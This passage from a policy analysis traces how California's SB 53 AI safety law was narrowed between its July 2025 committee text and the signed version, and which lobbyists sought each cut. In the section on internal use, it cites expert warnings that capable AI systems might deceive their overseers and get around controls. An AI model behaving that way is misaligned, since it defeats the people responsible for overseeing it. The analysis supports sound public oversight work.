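The July text also required all of this "in specific detail", while the signed law requires only a description of how a developer "approaches" each topic. The difference is clearest for thresholds. Under the July text, a company might have written that if a model can guide untrained volunteers through most of the steps of making a pathogen, it will not release the model until a filter blocks such requests. Under the signed law, it could write that a panel of experts sets its thresholds and recommends suitable safeguards. An investigator could check the promise about the filter against what the company did, but could check very little in the statement about the panel.

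The co-sponsors' July letter described the bill as requiring companies to be "transparent about the approaches they are using", which is close to what the law now requires. This suggests that they cared more about having a binding public document than about its exact contents. It doesn't prove that they were happy to lose the detail, because they were answering the charge that the bill imposed technical standards.

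The loss of the reproducibility and shutdown topics matters less, because a developer could have satisfied the July text by writing that outsiders could reproduce none of its results, or that it had no way to shut its models down. Either statement would have been embarrassing to publish, and the requirement was presumably meant to work through that embarrassment.

Advocates could reasonably claim one improvement in the September list. A framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The July list did not cover how companies decide on internal use.

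The trade groups argued against detailed disclosure mainly on security grounds. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that describing how a company protects its model weights was almost like a bank posting its camera layout, guard routines and vault schedule online. They quoted the Working Group's advice that companies can safely publish general details about risks but should disclose "concrete vulnerabilities" carefully, after warning those who can fix them.

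The comparison to a bank isn't a good one because the July text of SB 53 didn't require companies to publish everything. It let a developer redact whatever it needed to protect its cybersecurity, so the bank could have blacked out the plan.

### Transparency reports

The transparency report for each new model lost more of its content than the framework did, and the signed law requires only summaries. The July committee text required a developer to publish its risk assessment results, explain why its evidence supported them, and disclose whether the model had reached a danger threshold and what the developer did about it. The developer also had to explain why and how it decided to release the model, and describe the limitations of the assessments it relied on.

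The July 8 text required a developer to give reasons for a release only if the release "would pose a catastrophic risk", which few companies would ever admit. The committee removed that condition, so developers would have had to explain every release, although they could reuse an old explanation that still applied. The September text dropped the requirement.

The co-sponsors had defended this duty by name in their July letter. They traced it to a passage in the Working Group report about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The September staff analysis still quotes that passage, even though the clause based on it was gone by then. The duty was probably the most valuable thing the transparency report lost, because readers can't learn from test results alone why the company thought they were good enough.

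Suppose a developer runs six tests of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model does worse than human experts on four, matches them on one and beats them on one. An outside firm gets four days with the model under a contract that bars it from publishing its findings. The developer adds a filter for dangerous questions and releases the model.

Under the July committee text, the developer would have had to publish all six results, explain how they led to its conclusion, and disclose the four days, the contract, its reasons for the release and the weak points of its tests. Under the signed law, it could probably write that it assessed biological risk under its framework, judged the risk acceptable with safeguards in place, and involved an outside evaluator. If that summary concealed the two bad results, it might break the rule against misleading statements, but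 the Attorney General would first have to find out about them.

Some companies were already voluntarily publishing more than the law requires. In one document, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a revision within months might reach the "critical capability level", which it defined as significant help with major attacks that cuts their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. Readers could learn from this what worried Google, how close the model was to that level, and roughly when to check again. A company that publishes this much could switch to a much shorter summary and still comply.

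In a letter of support that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in September, Anthropic gave a good argument for even a weak duty when it warned that, without the bill, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The law prevents them from cutting back to nothing, but its minimum is well below what the most open companies publish, and it only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

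Staff complained in July that companies' model cards vary so much in depth that some models can look safer than they are. The signed law's findings accordingly call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law sets no standard format and lets each company choose its own tests and the length of its summary. Competing companies' reports may therefore remain hard to compare.

The drafters also softened the findings. The July text referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the signed law refers to "concern". The July text also warned that companies' internal research could create a "significant information asymmetry" between insiders and the public. The drafters replaced this warning with a sentence about how more information would benefit public trust. Findings impose no duties, but courts sometimes consult them when a statute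 is unclear.

### Risks from internal use

A company can use a powerful model for months before releasing it, for example to write code or help train the next model. Committee staff wrote that the most serious risks may emerge in this period, and the Working Group warned that capable systems might learn to deceive their overseers and get around controls. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, so these reports don't help during this period.

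The July texts required a large developer to post on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The September text requires it to send Cal OES a summary instead. The law exempts these summaries from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't obtain them. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

The September text is stricter about timing. The July version required a developer's protocol to specify a reporting schedule in days but set no limit, so a developer could have chosen 1,000 days. The law's default is every three months, and any other schedule must be "reasonable".

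That is a small gain compared with the loss of publication, and the law is vague about what happens to a summary after it arrives. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports, but the law doesn't require it to review the summaries. It may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature and the governor, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. The yearly public reporting on incidents doesn't have to include them either. Legislators might therefore never hear of an alarming risk described in a summary.

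The trade groups objected even to the confidential version. In September they called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that without "ironclad safeguards" criminals or foreign governments might obtain the information. The law partly addresses this by requiring Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access. Still, one state office will hold risk summaries from all the leading developers, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Published, redacted assessments would have avoided that problem because companies would have kept the sensitive parts to themselves.

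One of the two OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased, so the law did not require a transparency report on it. If OpenAI had assessed the risks of using that model internally, it would have sent Cal OES a summary. Under the bill's July 2025 text, OpenAI would have had to publish at least a redacted version of the assessment, on whatever schedule it had set.

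### Redactions

The July 8 text already let developers redact material to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and the September text kept the same grounds. Advocates therefore did not concede trade-secret redactions, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists them among the ways the final law was weaker.

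The trade groups wanted developers to be able to withhold more. In July they asked for a right to redact other "confidential or proprietary information", which could have covered nearly anything a company preferred not to publish. In September they argued that the bill should exempt such information from disclosure instead of making developers justify each redaction. The Chamber of Progress had complained that even describing "the character and justification" of a redaction might reveal strategies or weaknesses.

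The drafters didn't accept any of this. The clause already addresses the Chamber of Progress's objection, because a developer has to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows. A company hiding a security measure can write "details of our access controls, withheld for cybersecurity reasons" without revealing those details. The rule is useful because readers still learn that something is missing.

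Even so, the move to summaries weakened the rule without changing its wording. Under the July text, a developer withholding a test result had to mark the gap and explain it. Because summaries always leave things out, a developer can now omit the same result without marking the gap, unless the omission makes the summary misleading.

### False statements made in good faith

The July 8 text prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how a developer managed it. The committee extended the ban to statements about whether the developer was following its protocol. Neither version made an exception for honest mistakes.

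In July, the trade groups asked for an exemption that would limit the ban to statements made "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly". The September text exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer must meet both conditions, so this exemption is narrower than the one the trade groups requested. Each statement in the table is false in a way that matters.

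| Statement | July committee text | "Intentionally or recklessly" | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, and carefully checked | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| Honest, but careless | Violation | No violation | Violation |
| Made without caring whether it was true | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Deliberate lie | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Suppose an executive announces that a model can't help anyone build a chemical weapon, and a later discovery proves the claim wrong. Under the signed law, the company is safe if competent staff had tested the model thoroughly. If the executive never asked whether anyone had run the tests, the company has probably broken the law, even if the executive sincerely believed the claim.

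This seems a fair compromise and the easiest of the September changes to defend. Testing of these models is a young science, so even careful people will publish conclusions that turn out to be wrong. If companies could be fined for honest and careful mistakes, they would have a reason to publish as little as possible, when the advocates wanted them to publish more.

### Which workers the law protects

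The whistleblower chapter was in SB 53 before the transparency rules were added. When the *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) came out for an April hearing, the bill had two parts, that chapter and CalCompute.

The July committee text defined an employee as anyone "who performs services for an employer". It explicitly included corporate officers, as well as contractors, freelancers, board members and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. Another clause protected companies that supplied goods or services related to catastrophic risk. A developer couldn't use a contract to stop these companies or their staff from warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself.

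The signed law protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The drafters removed both the list of contractors and advisers and the clause on suppliers.

They also raised the threshold for reporting a danger. Under the July version, a worker needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Now the worker needs reasonable cause to believe that such a risk creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. In both versions, a worker could instead report a violation of the act's transparency rules.

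| Worker | What the July committee text protected | What the law protects now |
|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for catastrophic risk | Reports of dangers or violations | The same, with a higher bar for dangers |
| Engineer on an unrelated product | Reports of dangers or violations | Reports of violations only |
| Freelancer who tests models for catastrophic risk | Reports of dangers or violations | Nothing under SB 53 |
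| Staff of an outside testing company | Freedom from contracts that forbid such reports | Nothing under SB 53 |
| Unpaid adviser on catastrophic risk | Reports of dangers or violations | Nothing under SB 53 |

The engineer in the second row keeps some protection under an older law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees it doesn't cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this protection extends to any employee who reports a company for breaking SB 53, because the bill's duties are legally binding. An engineer who discovers that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework is therefore protected if they report it.

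The engineer lost protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The Working Group had singled out that gap because a company can legally take a serious risk. A vague framework widens the gap, because a dangerous decision is less likely to be a violation when the company has promised less.

A smaller change limits which disclosures to colleagues are protected. The July text protected a disclosure to any colleague with authority to investigate the problem. The signed law also requires that colleague to be a covered employee or to have authority over the worker. A risk researcher who takes a concern to a company lawyer in another department may therefore not be protected by SB 53. Neither version protected disclosures to journalists or the public.

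Large frontier developers must still run an anonymous internal reporting channel. As Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes, the company must update the whistleblower monthly and share reports with its officers and directors quarterly, leaving out anyone the report accuses. But the law guarantees access to the channel only for covered employees, whereas the July version opened it to everyone it counted as an employee.

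### Outside testers

The September text removed two safeguards for outside testers. Under the July text, the contract of the firm in the earlier example, which had four days with the model, couldn't have stopped it from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. The developer would also have had to publish the contract's limits on what the firm could disclose. Now, if the firm finds something alarming, it may have to choose between staying silent and risking a lawsuit for breach of contract, and the public has no way to know that it faced that choice.

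Even the July clause, which barred contracts that silenced a supplier, didn't stop a developer from dropping a supplier that had spoken up. A small testing company with one or two large clients might have kept quiet anyway.

Some people whom companies call contractors may still have protection. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points to the state's broad definitions of "employee" and its rules on joint employers, and suggests that developers consider making sure their contractors follow compliant practices too. A court might decide that someone an agency supplies to work full-time on a risk team is really the developer's employee. That argument would be much harder to make for an independent testing firm.

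In their July letter, the trade groups objected to calling contractors "employees" because it could blur the legal line between the two groups and expose companies to claims that they had misclassified workers. They proposed a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The September text adopted a similar term, "covered employee", but left contractors out, so on this point the advocates lost more than the trade groups had requested in writing.

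The groups had a broader worry about abuse. They wrote that whistleblowers might damage a company's trade secrets, intellectual property or reputation, and that people "involved with" assessing risk could include everyone who tests a model. The law's narrower phrase, "responsible for", partly addresses that complaint. However, the July protections covered only reports to authorities or within the company, so they didn't permit anyone to give secrets to a competitor or a newspaper.

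### A special rule for one industry

By September the trade groups were arguing against the whole chapter. They wrote that California's whistleblower law was already robust and that a separate standard for AI would confuse people and set a bad precedent. They cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a state law that protects workers who report unsafe working conditions. They said existing law works because it is tied to illegal conduct, which is a clear line, whereas researchers often disagree about what is risky.

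They were right that the general law is strong. A commentator in Out of Control's *More on SB 53* also writes that California already had significant protections. He suspects that AI bills so often include whistleblower rules because of the culture of the labs, whose founders saw their own work as potentially catastrophic.

But the examples in the letter don't fit the problem. The law on working conditions covers dangers to workers, and a model that helps someone make a weapon mostly endangers people outside the company. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers corporate fraud. The co-sponsors answered the demand for a clear legal line by saying, as the Working Group had, that some dangerous conduct isn't yet illegal. Almost no law governed how companies develop frontier models, so a rule that protected only reports of illegal conduct would have protected very little. SB 53 somewhat weakened the case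 for a special rule by turning companies' safety promises into legal duties, which the general whistleblower law covers.

The trade groups reasonably called "specific and substantial danger" subjective, but the vagueness hurts workers more than companies, because an employee has to decide whether to risk a career before any court has explained what the words mean. The phrase also set a higher bar for protection than the July text did.

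The legislature gave the narrowed chapter little scrutiny. According to the July analysis, whistleblower rules fell under the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which didn't hear the bill again after the cuts. Nobody has publicly explained why contractors were dropped. A San Francisco Public Press photo caption reports that at a later event the bill's sponsor, evidently Wiener, could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

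## Which concessions answered industry, and which answered the governor?

People involved with SB 53 have given two explanations for its September cuts. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September 11 hearing, lists thirteen ways in which the bill had become narrower, all "to address opposition concerns". At the hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener said that after the July vote he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" and then taken a series of amendments on the Assembly floor.

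Both explanations can be true, since an association that dislikes a bill can lobby both its author and the governor. But neither staff nor Wiener identified who had asked for any particular cut, and not all thirteen items fit the staff's label. One of them is the short transparency report for companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Staff counted it as a narrowing, while Adam Billen of Encode told the hearing that it was a new requirement. Staff were comparing it with the July committee text, and Billen was probably comparing it with the September 2 text.

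The letters that companies and trade groups wrote that summer are better evidence, because they show who asked for what before the text changed. They still can't prove that a request caused a change, since Wiener had said in July that the draft would keep changing, and several people may have wanted the same change.

### The trade associations' two letters

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and their allies sent lawmakers a long letter on July 12, four days after Wiener added the transparency rules and four days before the committee heard them. The committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), reprinted the letter, and most of the later changes in wording can be traced to it.

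The trade groups complained in their letter that the bill used three overlapping terms (catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and dangerous capability) and asked the drafters to unify them. The September text partly did so. The looser wording for frameworks, the summaries in transparency reports and the exception for good-faith statements also answer requests in the letter, though the exception is narrower than the groups wanted.

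They also objected that the July 8 text allowed the Attorney General to issue new rules every year on who was covered but did not require the office to do so, which meant it could just as easily wait five years. The advisory report that replaced this power must come out every year, which answers the objection.

The groups wrote again in September, after the floor amendments, and still opposed the bill unless it changed further. But they thanked lawmakers for "improvements made to the bill over the last several weeks" and named two, the lower level of detail in frameworks and the move to summaries in transparency reports. Of the published evidence, this letter comes closest to showing that the September cuts answered industry's objections.

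Neither letter shows what the associations thought of the July committee text while it was in print. The July letter responds to the July 8 text, which had no audits, revenue threshold or penalty amounts. By the time of the September letter, the audits were gone and the top penalty had fallen. The associations' silence about audits therefore proves very little. They called the $1 million maximum "excessive" in September, so they probably disliked the earlier $10 million maximum too.

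The amendments did not remove any opponent from the committee's list. In July the list had six organizations that opposed the bill or opposed it unless amended. In September it had nine, because the Consumer Technology Association, a Los Angeles business federation and a software association had joined. Some of the listed positions may have been out of date, but four trade associations sent representatives to the September 11 hearing, and none had dropped its opposition. If lawmakers made the cuts to win over the associations, the cuts failed. They make more sense as an attempt to satisfy someone who would be listening to the associations, most obviously the governor.

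The trade groups seem to have understood this. They presented nearly every request as a way to bring the bill closer to the report by the governor's Working Group, and they quoted Newsom's SB 1047 veto message to lawmakers.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On August 11, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote directly to Newsom about state rules on frontier models. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies sign the EU code voluntarily to show how they will meet the EU's AI Act. CAISI evaluates models for capabilities relevant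 to national security.

OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI. Under Lehane's proposal, it would have satisfied a California safety law on the day the law took effect, without doing anything new.

Lehane's letter names no bill. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by a critic who publishes as nomadsvagabonds (2025), describes it as an attack on the core of SB 53. The blog is a weak source, but this reading is very likely right, because SB 53 was then pending and covered the same subject. The day after the letter, OpenAI (2025) published a summary that complained of a "patchwork" of state rules and compared the danger to California's environmental review law, which it said had made housing much harder to build.

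Lehane was right that federal and international bodies can run tests a state can't, because some tests need classified or sensitive information. This was his best argument, but SB 53 doesn't require California to test anything. It requires companies to publish what they do and tell the state when something goes wrong, and an agreement with a federal laboratory doesn't give Californians either of those things. He also proposed that signing a code or agreement should be enough, but a company can sign one and then fail to follow it.

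Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies are better able to bear. This request loosely matches another concession, the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which appeared in print three weeks later. Lehane suggested no figure, however, and the bill already exempted companies below $100 million. OpenAI was far above both thresholds and gained nothing directly from the change. The letter does at least show that a frontier developer was arguing for a wider exemption, while the trade associations were arguing against any test based on a developer's size.

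Lehane offered to discuss all this with Newsom's staff. Whether they talked, and what they said, the letter can't show.

### The subpoena

In October 2025, less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that summer with a subpoena from OpenAI. He wrote that it demanded his private messages with California legislators and other people. OpenAI had issued the subpoena as part of its court fight with Elon Musk. Calvin accused the company of using that case as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and of trying to weaken SB 53.

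Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a public reply that Encode had involved itself in the lawsuit by filing a brief supporting Musk's position, which gave OpenAI good reason to ask who was funding it. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on harmonizing it with other standards.

Kwon's account of the lobbying is defensible if read narrowly, because OpenAI is not on any published list of the bill's opponents. But in August "harmonizing" had meant exempting a company from the state's requirements altogether, which a co-sponsor could reasonably call weakening the bill. The subpoena shows how bad relations were between a sponsor of the bill and a company it would cover, but it doesn't connect OpenAI with any particular cut.

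### Federal rules and local rules

The September text gave OpenAI a small part of what Lehane had asked for. It lets Cal OES accept certain federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of California's reporting rules if they are at least as strict, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025).

Under Lehane's proposal, a developer that had signed both the EU code and an agreement with CAISI would owe California nothing further. The signed law still requires that developer to publish a framework, follow it, publish transparency reports and send Cal OES its summaries of internal risk. The EU code doesn't help it, because Cal OES can designate only federal documents. A private agreement with CAISI probably doesn't count either, since it isn't a law, a regulation or a guidance document. The developer could switch to federal rules for its incident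 reports only if such rules existed and Cal OES had designated them.

Several parties might have wanted the clause that makes SB 53 give way to equally strict federal rules. Anthropic preferred federal rules. Newsom had written in 2024 that a California-only approach might be warranted "especially absent federal action by Congress", which implies that California could step back if Congress acted. Wiener told the September hearing that one federal regulation would be ideal, but said that Congress had never passed even a basic privacy law and that he wasn't holding his breath. MultiState also reported in September that Senator Ted Cruz considered a federal moratorium on state AI rules still alive. The clause helps California answer the charge that it is building a patchwork.

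Deference to the federal government wasn't new, either. The July committee text already would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law preempted it.

The advocates lost nothing from the federal clause on the day it passed, because there was no equivalent federal reporting rule to designate. The risk is that a later governor could take a generous view of what counts as equivalent, since Cal OES, which makes the decision, is part of the governor's administration.

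The other late addition bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The July committee text made the bill's duties "cumulative" with any others and did not stop a city from adding its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so advocates who had just lost statewide audits might have asked the city's supervisors for an audit ordinance. The addition rules out such an ordinance, at least for catastrophic risk.

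I doubt many cities would have tried it.

Advocates probably gave up little by accepting a ban on local AI safety rules, since few cities or counties have the staff to check a frontier developer's safety work, and a company could escape a hostile ordinance by moving its offices a few miles. No published letter contains a request for the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about a patchwork of state rules, and a ban on local rules addresses the same complaint on a smaller scale, but that similarity doesn't show that the ban was a response to them.

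Both clauses are additions to the bill. They count as concessions only because they weakened two existing provisions, the duty to report incidents to the state and the rule that the bill's duties would apply in addition to any others.

### The companies that stayed silent, and the one that didn't

At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms weren't taking a position on the bill. He said he couldn't speak for them. When she pointed out that he had met with them, he still wouldn't guess and said only that they hadn't come.

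Meta and Google appear on none of the legislature's lists. The Senate floor analysis, as CalMatters reproduces it, names eight opponents as of September 9, all of them associations. Both companies belong to one of these, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, so they may not have needed to write letters of their own. They also had a reason not to oppose the bill in their own names. A press release from Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily, so a company that openly attacked the bill would have had to explain which of those commitments it didn't want to be held to.

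Venture investors are missing from the lists of opponents too. Omidyar Network, one of the few investment organizations to take a formal position, supported the bill. These companies and investors could still have pressed their views in meetings, which a list of letters doesn't record.

The associations' members did not all agree, so industry had no single set of demands. The disagreement was clearest over company size. The July 12 letter has a section on "areas of competing viewpoints in industry", with a warning that lawmakers should avoid giving some companies an advantage.

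Anthropic's part in that dispute began on July 7, the day before Wiener added the transparency rules, when it published its own proposal for transparency in frontier AI. Committee staff cited that proposal for the $100 million revenue figure.

On September 8, three days after the floor amendments, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, while repeating that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. According to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), it was the first large AI company to do so. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised both Newsom and Wiener and called the bill consistent with the governor's direction, which suggests that the letter was also meant for the governor's office.

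MultiState wrote that Wiener had engaged industry groups to gain support and had earned Anthropic's endorsement. The content of the September cuts suggests they were not made to win that endorsement, although the timing fits. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reported that Anthropic saw gaps in the computing threshold and wanted more detailed testing requirements, but the September text had just made those requirements less detailed. Anthropic may have wanted other cuts, and nobody can say whether it would have endorsed the July committee text.

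### What the administration wanted

Wiener and Billen both told the September hearing that the administration had taken part in negotiations, and both linked it to the final round of amendments, on September 5. Neither named a change it had requested. The amendments on audits and the $500 million threshold came in the previous round, but Wiener listed the recent changes without separating the two rounds, so his testimony doesn't rule out that the administration influenced both.

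When the bill reached Newsom's desk, MultiState reported that he hadn't indicated whether he would sign it and that he had previously worried that too much AI regulation could hurt the state's competitiveness. The co-sponsors had therefore accepted amendments negotiated with his staff without a public promise that he would sign the bill.

The choice of agencies may be the best clue to what the governor's office wanted. Cal OES took over the incident reports, and the Department of Technology took over the advice on definitions. Both belong to the governor's administration, whereas the Attorney General is elected separately and doesn't answer to the governor.

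The governor's office probably had an opinion about giving new powers to an independent official, the Attorney General, but this is an inference from the structure of state government that no one has confirmed. Committee staff and trade groups had doubted that the Attorney General was suited to the work, and those doubts could also explain the move.

The lower tier of duties is the other change that seems to answer Newsom. MultiState links it to his veto of SB 1047, which it says reflected his concern about risks from small developers. By this account, Wiener responded by requiring a basic transparency report from every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

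The explanation is plausible but doesn't quite match Newsom's veto message, which warned about "smaller, specialized models", not small companies. A drafter who took that warning literally would have kept the July duties for models below the computing threshold, but the September text dropped them. Either Newsom's office had stopped caring about the point by September, or the trade groups' request to stop treating all foundation models as frontier models had more influence.

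### Requests and outcomes

In the table, "documented" means someone asked for the change, or something very close to it, in a published letter. "Matching" means someone asked in a letter for something vaguer or broader. "Inference" means no one asked for the change in a published letter, but someone's interests or earlier statements suggest they wanted it. "None" means there is no evidence of who wanted it. The Working Group's advice comes from passages quoted by committee staff, the co-sponsors and the trade groups, and a dash means they quoted nothing on the point.

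| Change by September | Who is known to have asked | What the Working Group advised | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits removed | Nobody, though the Chamber of Commerce had called a registry of AI auditors premature in testimony on another bill | Independent outside assessment is essential | Inference |
| Revenue threshold raised to $500 million | OpenAI, in general terms | Avoid thresholds based on a company's size | Matching |
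| Models below the computing line left out | Trade groups, July | Use computing, if at all, as a first filter | Documented |
| Attorney General's power to redefine coverage replaced by yearly advice | Trade groups, July | Keep a way to update thresholds and replace them | Documented |
| Definition of catastrophic risk narrowed | Trade groups, July | Focus on risks beyond those of earlier technology | Documented |
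| Incidents limited mostly to actual injuries | Trade groups asked for fewer vague triggers | Other industries' systems also collect near misses | Matching |
| Frameworks describe "approaches" | Trade groups, July, with thanks in September | Publish general details, and handle specific vulnerabilities carefully | Documented |
| Transparency reports cut to summaries | Trade groups, July, with thanks in September | Disclose assessments and the reasoning behind them | Documented |
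| Internal-use assessments made confidential | Nobody, though the trade groups had general worries about security | Oversight of internal testing is critical | Inference |
| Exception for good-faith statements | Trade groups, July, who wanted a wider one | – | Documented |
| Top penalty cut to $1 million | Nobody | – | None |
| Contractors and outside testers lose protection | Trade groups, July, who would have kept contractors under another name | – | Documented in part |
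| Higher bar for reporting a danger | Nobody | Consider protecting reports of risks that break no law | None |
| Reports go to Cal OES | Nobody, though staff had doubted the Attorney General's fitness for emergencies | – | Inference |
| Federal reporting rules can substitute | OpenAI, which wanted much more | Draw on federal institutions for risk evaluations | Matching |
| Local rules barred | Nobody | – | None |

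The trade associations have the strongest claim to the changes in wording, which most affect what companies write down. No concession is documented as a response to the governor's office. That difference reflects how each side works as much as how much influence it had, since associations put their demands in letters that committee staff reprint, while a governor's staff can make theirs by phone.

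Lawmakers went further on contractors than the trade groups' letter had asked. Someone may have requested the larger cut in private, or a drafter working quickly at the end of the session may have removed the whole list.

### Cuts that ran against the governor's experts

Billen's claim that the last amendments brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations is fair for the lower tier. Several other changes moved the bill further from them, which weakens any theory that Newsom's office simply wanted to write his experts' report into law.

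Audits are the clearest case, because the committee had added the clause specifically to carry out the Working Group's advice. If the administration asked to remove the clause, it was overruling its own panel. If not, the appropriations committee cut the provision that the governor's experts had done most to justify, and the governor's office evidently didn't insist on restoring it three days later.

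The same experts had recorded complaints that the evaluation field was immature. An official could simply have concluded that a mandate for 2030 was premature, though nobody has said so in public.

The revenue threshold was a concession to small companies, or to people worried about them. The governor's experts and the trade associations had both opposed tests based on a developer's size, and the opposition had argued against them in its main letter. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two frontier developers that wrote letters, both wanted smaller companies spared. So did Wiener, who told Dixon that he didn't want to put the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI".

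Incident reporting is a less obvious case. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a passage in which the Working Group praised other industries' reporting systems for collecting "near misses" as well as actual harm. The September text limited reports of theft and loss of control to cases with a death or an injury, which left out near misses such as a stolen model that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

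The higher bar for whistleblowers also went against the Working Group's report, and it seems to have pleased no one. The Working Group had suggested looking at "good faith" reporting in fields such as cybersecurity, which would have made it easier to qualify for protection. In a letter, the trade groups attacked the new wording, a "specific and substantial danger", as subjective, so they are unlikely to have proposed it. But in the same letter they described federal law as already protecting reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". A drafter may just have borrowed a familiar legal phrase, so this concession may not have been a response to anyone's demand.

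## What did the advocates hold on to, and was the trade a good one?

The advocates kept the basic design of the July 8 text. A large frontier developer still has to publish its safety practices, issue a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and the risks of models it uses internally, and let its safety staff warn the authorities. The Attorney General can still take it to court. By September, all of these provisions had been weakened in some way, though the duty to follow the published framework had become stronger.

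### The words "comply with"

The committee's July wording required a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety protocol, but it did not include the words "comply with". Those words were in the bill by September 2, according to the Legislature's floor analysis of that day's text, and they are in the signed law.

Supporters had talked in July as if the bill already required developers to follow their protocols. The co-sponsors wrote that developers would have to "write, publish, and follow" them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, told colleagues that companies would publish their protocols and "then they will have to follow them", Bloomberg Law reported. This reading was plausible, since a company can hardly implement a protocol that it ignores. But a company that skipped one promised test out of twenty could have argued that it had still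 implemented the protocol, and an auditor under the July version would have checked only whether it had "substantially complied". The signed law does not include the qualifier "substantially", and its penalty clause lists failure to comply as a violation.

The digest that the Legislature prints with the bill still describes a duty to write, implement and publish a framework, so people who read only the digest will miss the change.

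The amendments that added these words also removed the audits. There is no evidence that anyone traded one for the other. The two changes work badly together because, without the requirement for specific detail and the auditor's list of unclear passages, the duty to comply gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete specific promises.

A clause that survived from the July 8 text discourages companies from retreating to vaguer wording, because they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. One small gap is that a company could change its practice up to 30 days before publishing the change, and in the meantime the public would be reading promises the company had already dropped.

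### Smaller things that survived

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, including victims, researchers and advocacy groups. The July 8 text also let the public report incidents, but to the Attorney General. Cal OES must review developers' reports but need not review the public's, according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Outside testers could also report this way, but they would have no protection if their contract forbids them to speak.

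The whistleblower chapter also kept a wider reach than the rest of the act. At the September 11 hearing, Wiener said that its protections apply to smaller models as well, according to the CalMatters transcript. A risk researcher at a frontier developer is therefore protected when warning the state about a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, even though the company does not have to produce a transparency report on it. This recovers a little of what the advocates lost when the September text dropped smaller models, but only if a covered employee notices the danger and reports it.

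The confidential summaries of internal-use risk are much weaker than what the July texts required, but California had no such requirement before SB 53.

CalCompute came through the September amendments without cuts.

### What the co-sponsors said

The co-sponsors' fullest statement of what they valued is a July letter from Secure AI Project and its allies, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They praised several of the bill's provisions, so we can check what became of each. They did not rank the provisions or say which ones they would be willing to give up.

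| What the co-sponsors praised in July | What the signed law has |
|---|---|
| Companies write, publish and follow safety protocols | Kept, with less detail and an explicit duty to comply |
| Transparency reports give the results of risk assessments | Summaries of the results |
| Transparency reports give the reasoning behind a release | Nothing |
| Developers must report a defined set of incidents, and the public may | Kept, with a narrower set of incidents |
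| Employees can report catastrophic risks and violations | Kept for employees who work on these risks |
| The Attorney General can update who is covered | Yearly advice to the legislature |
| CalCompute | Kept |

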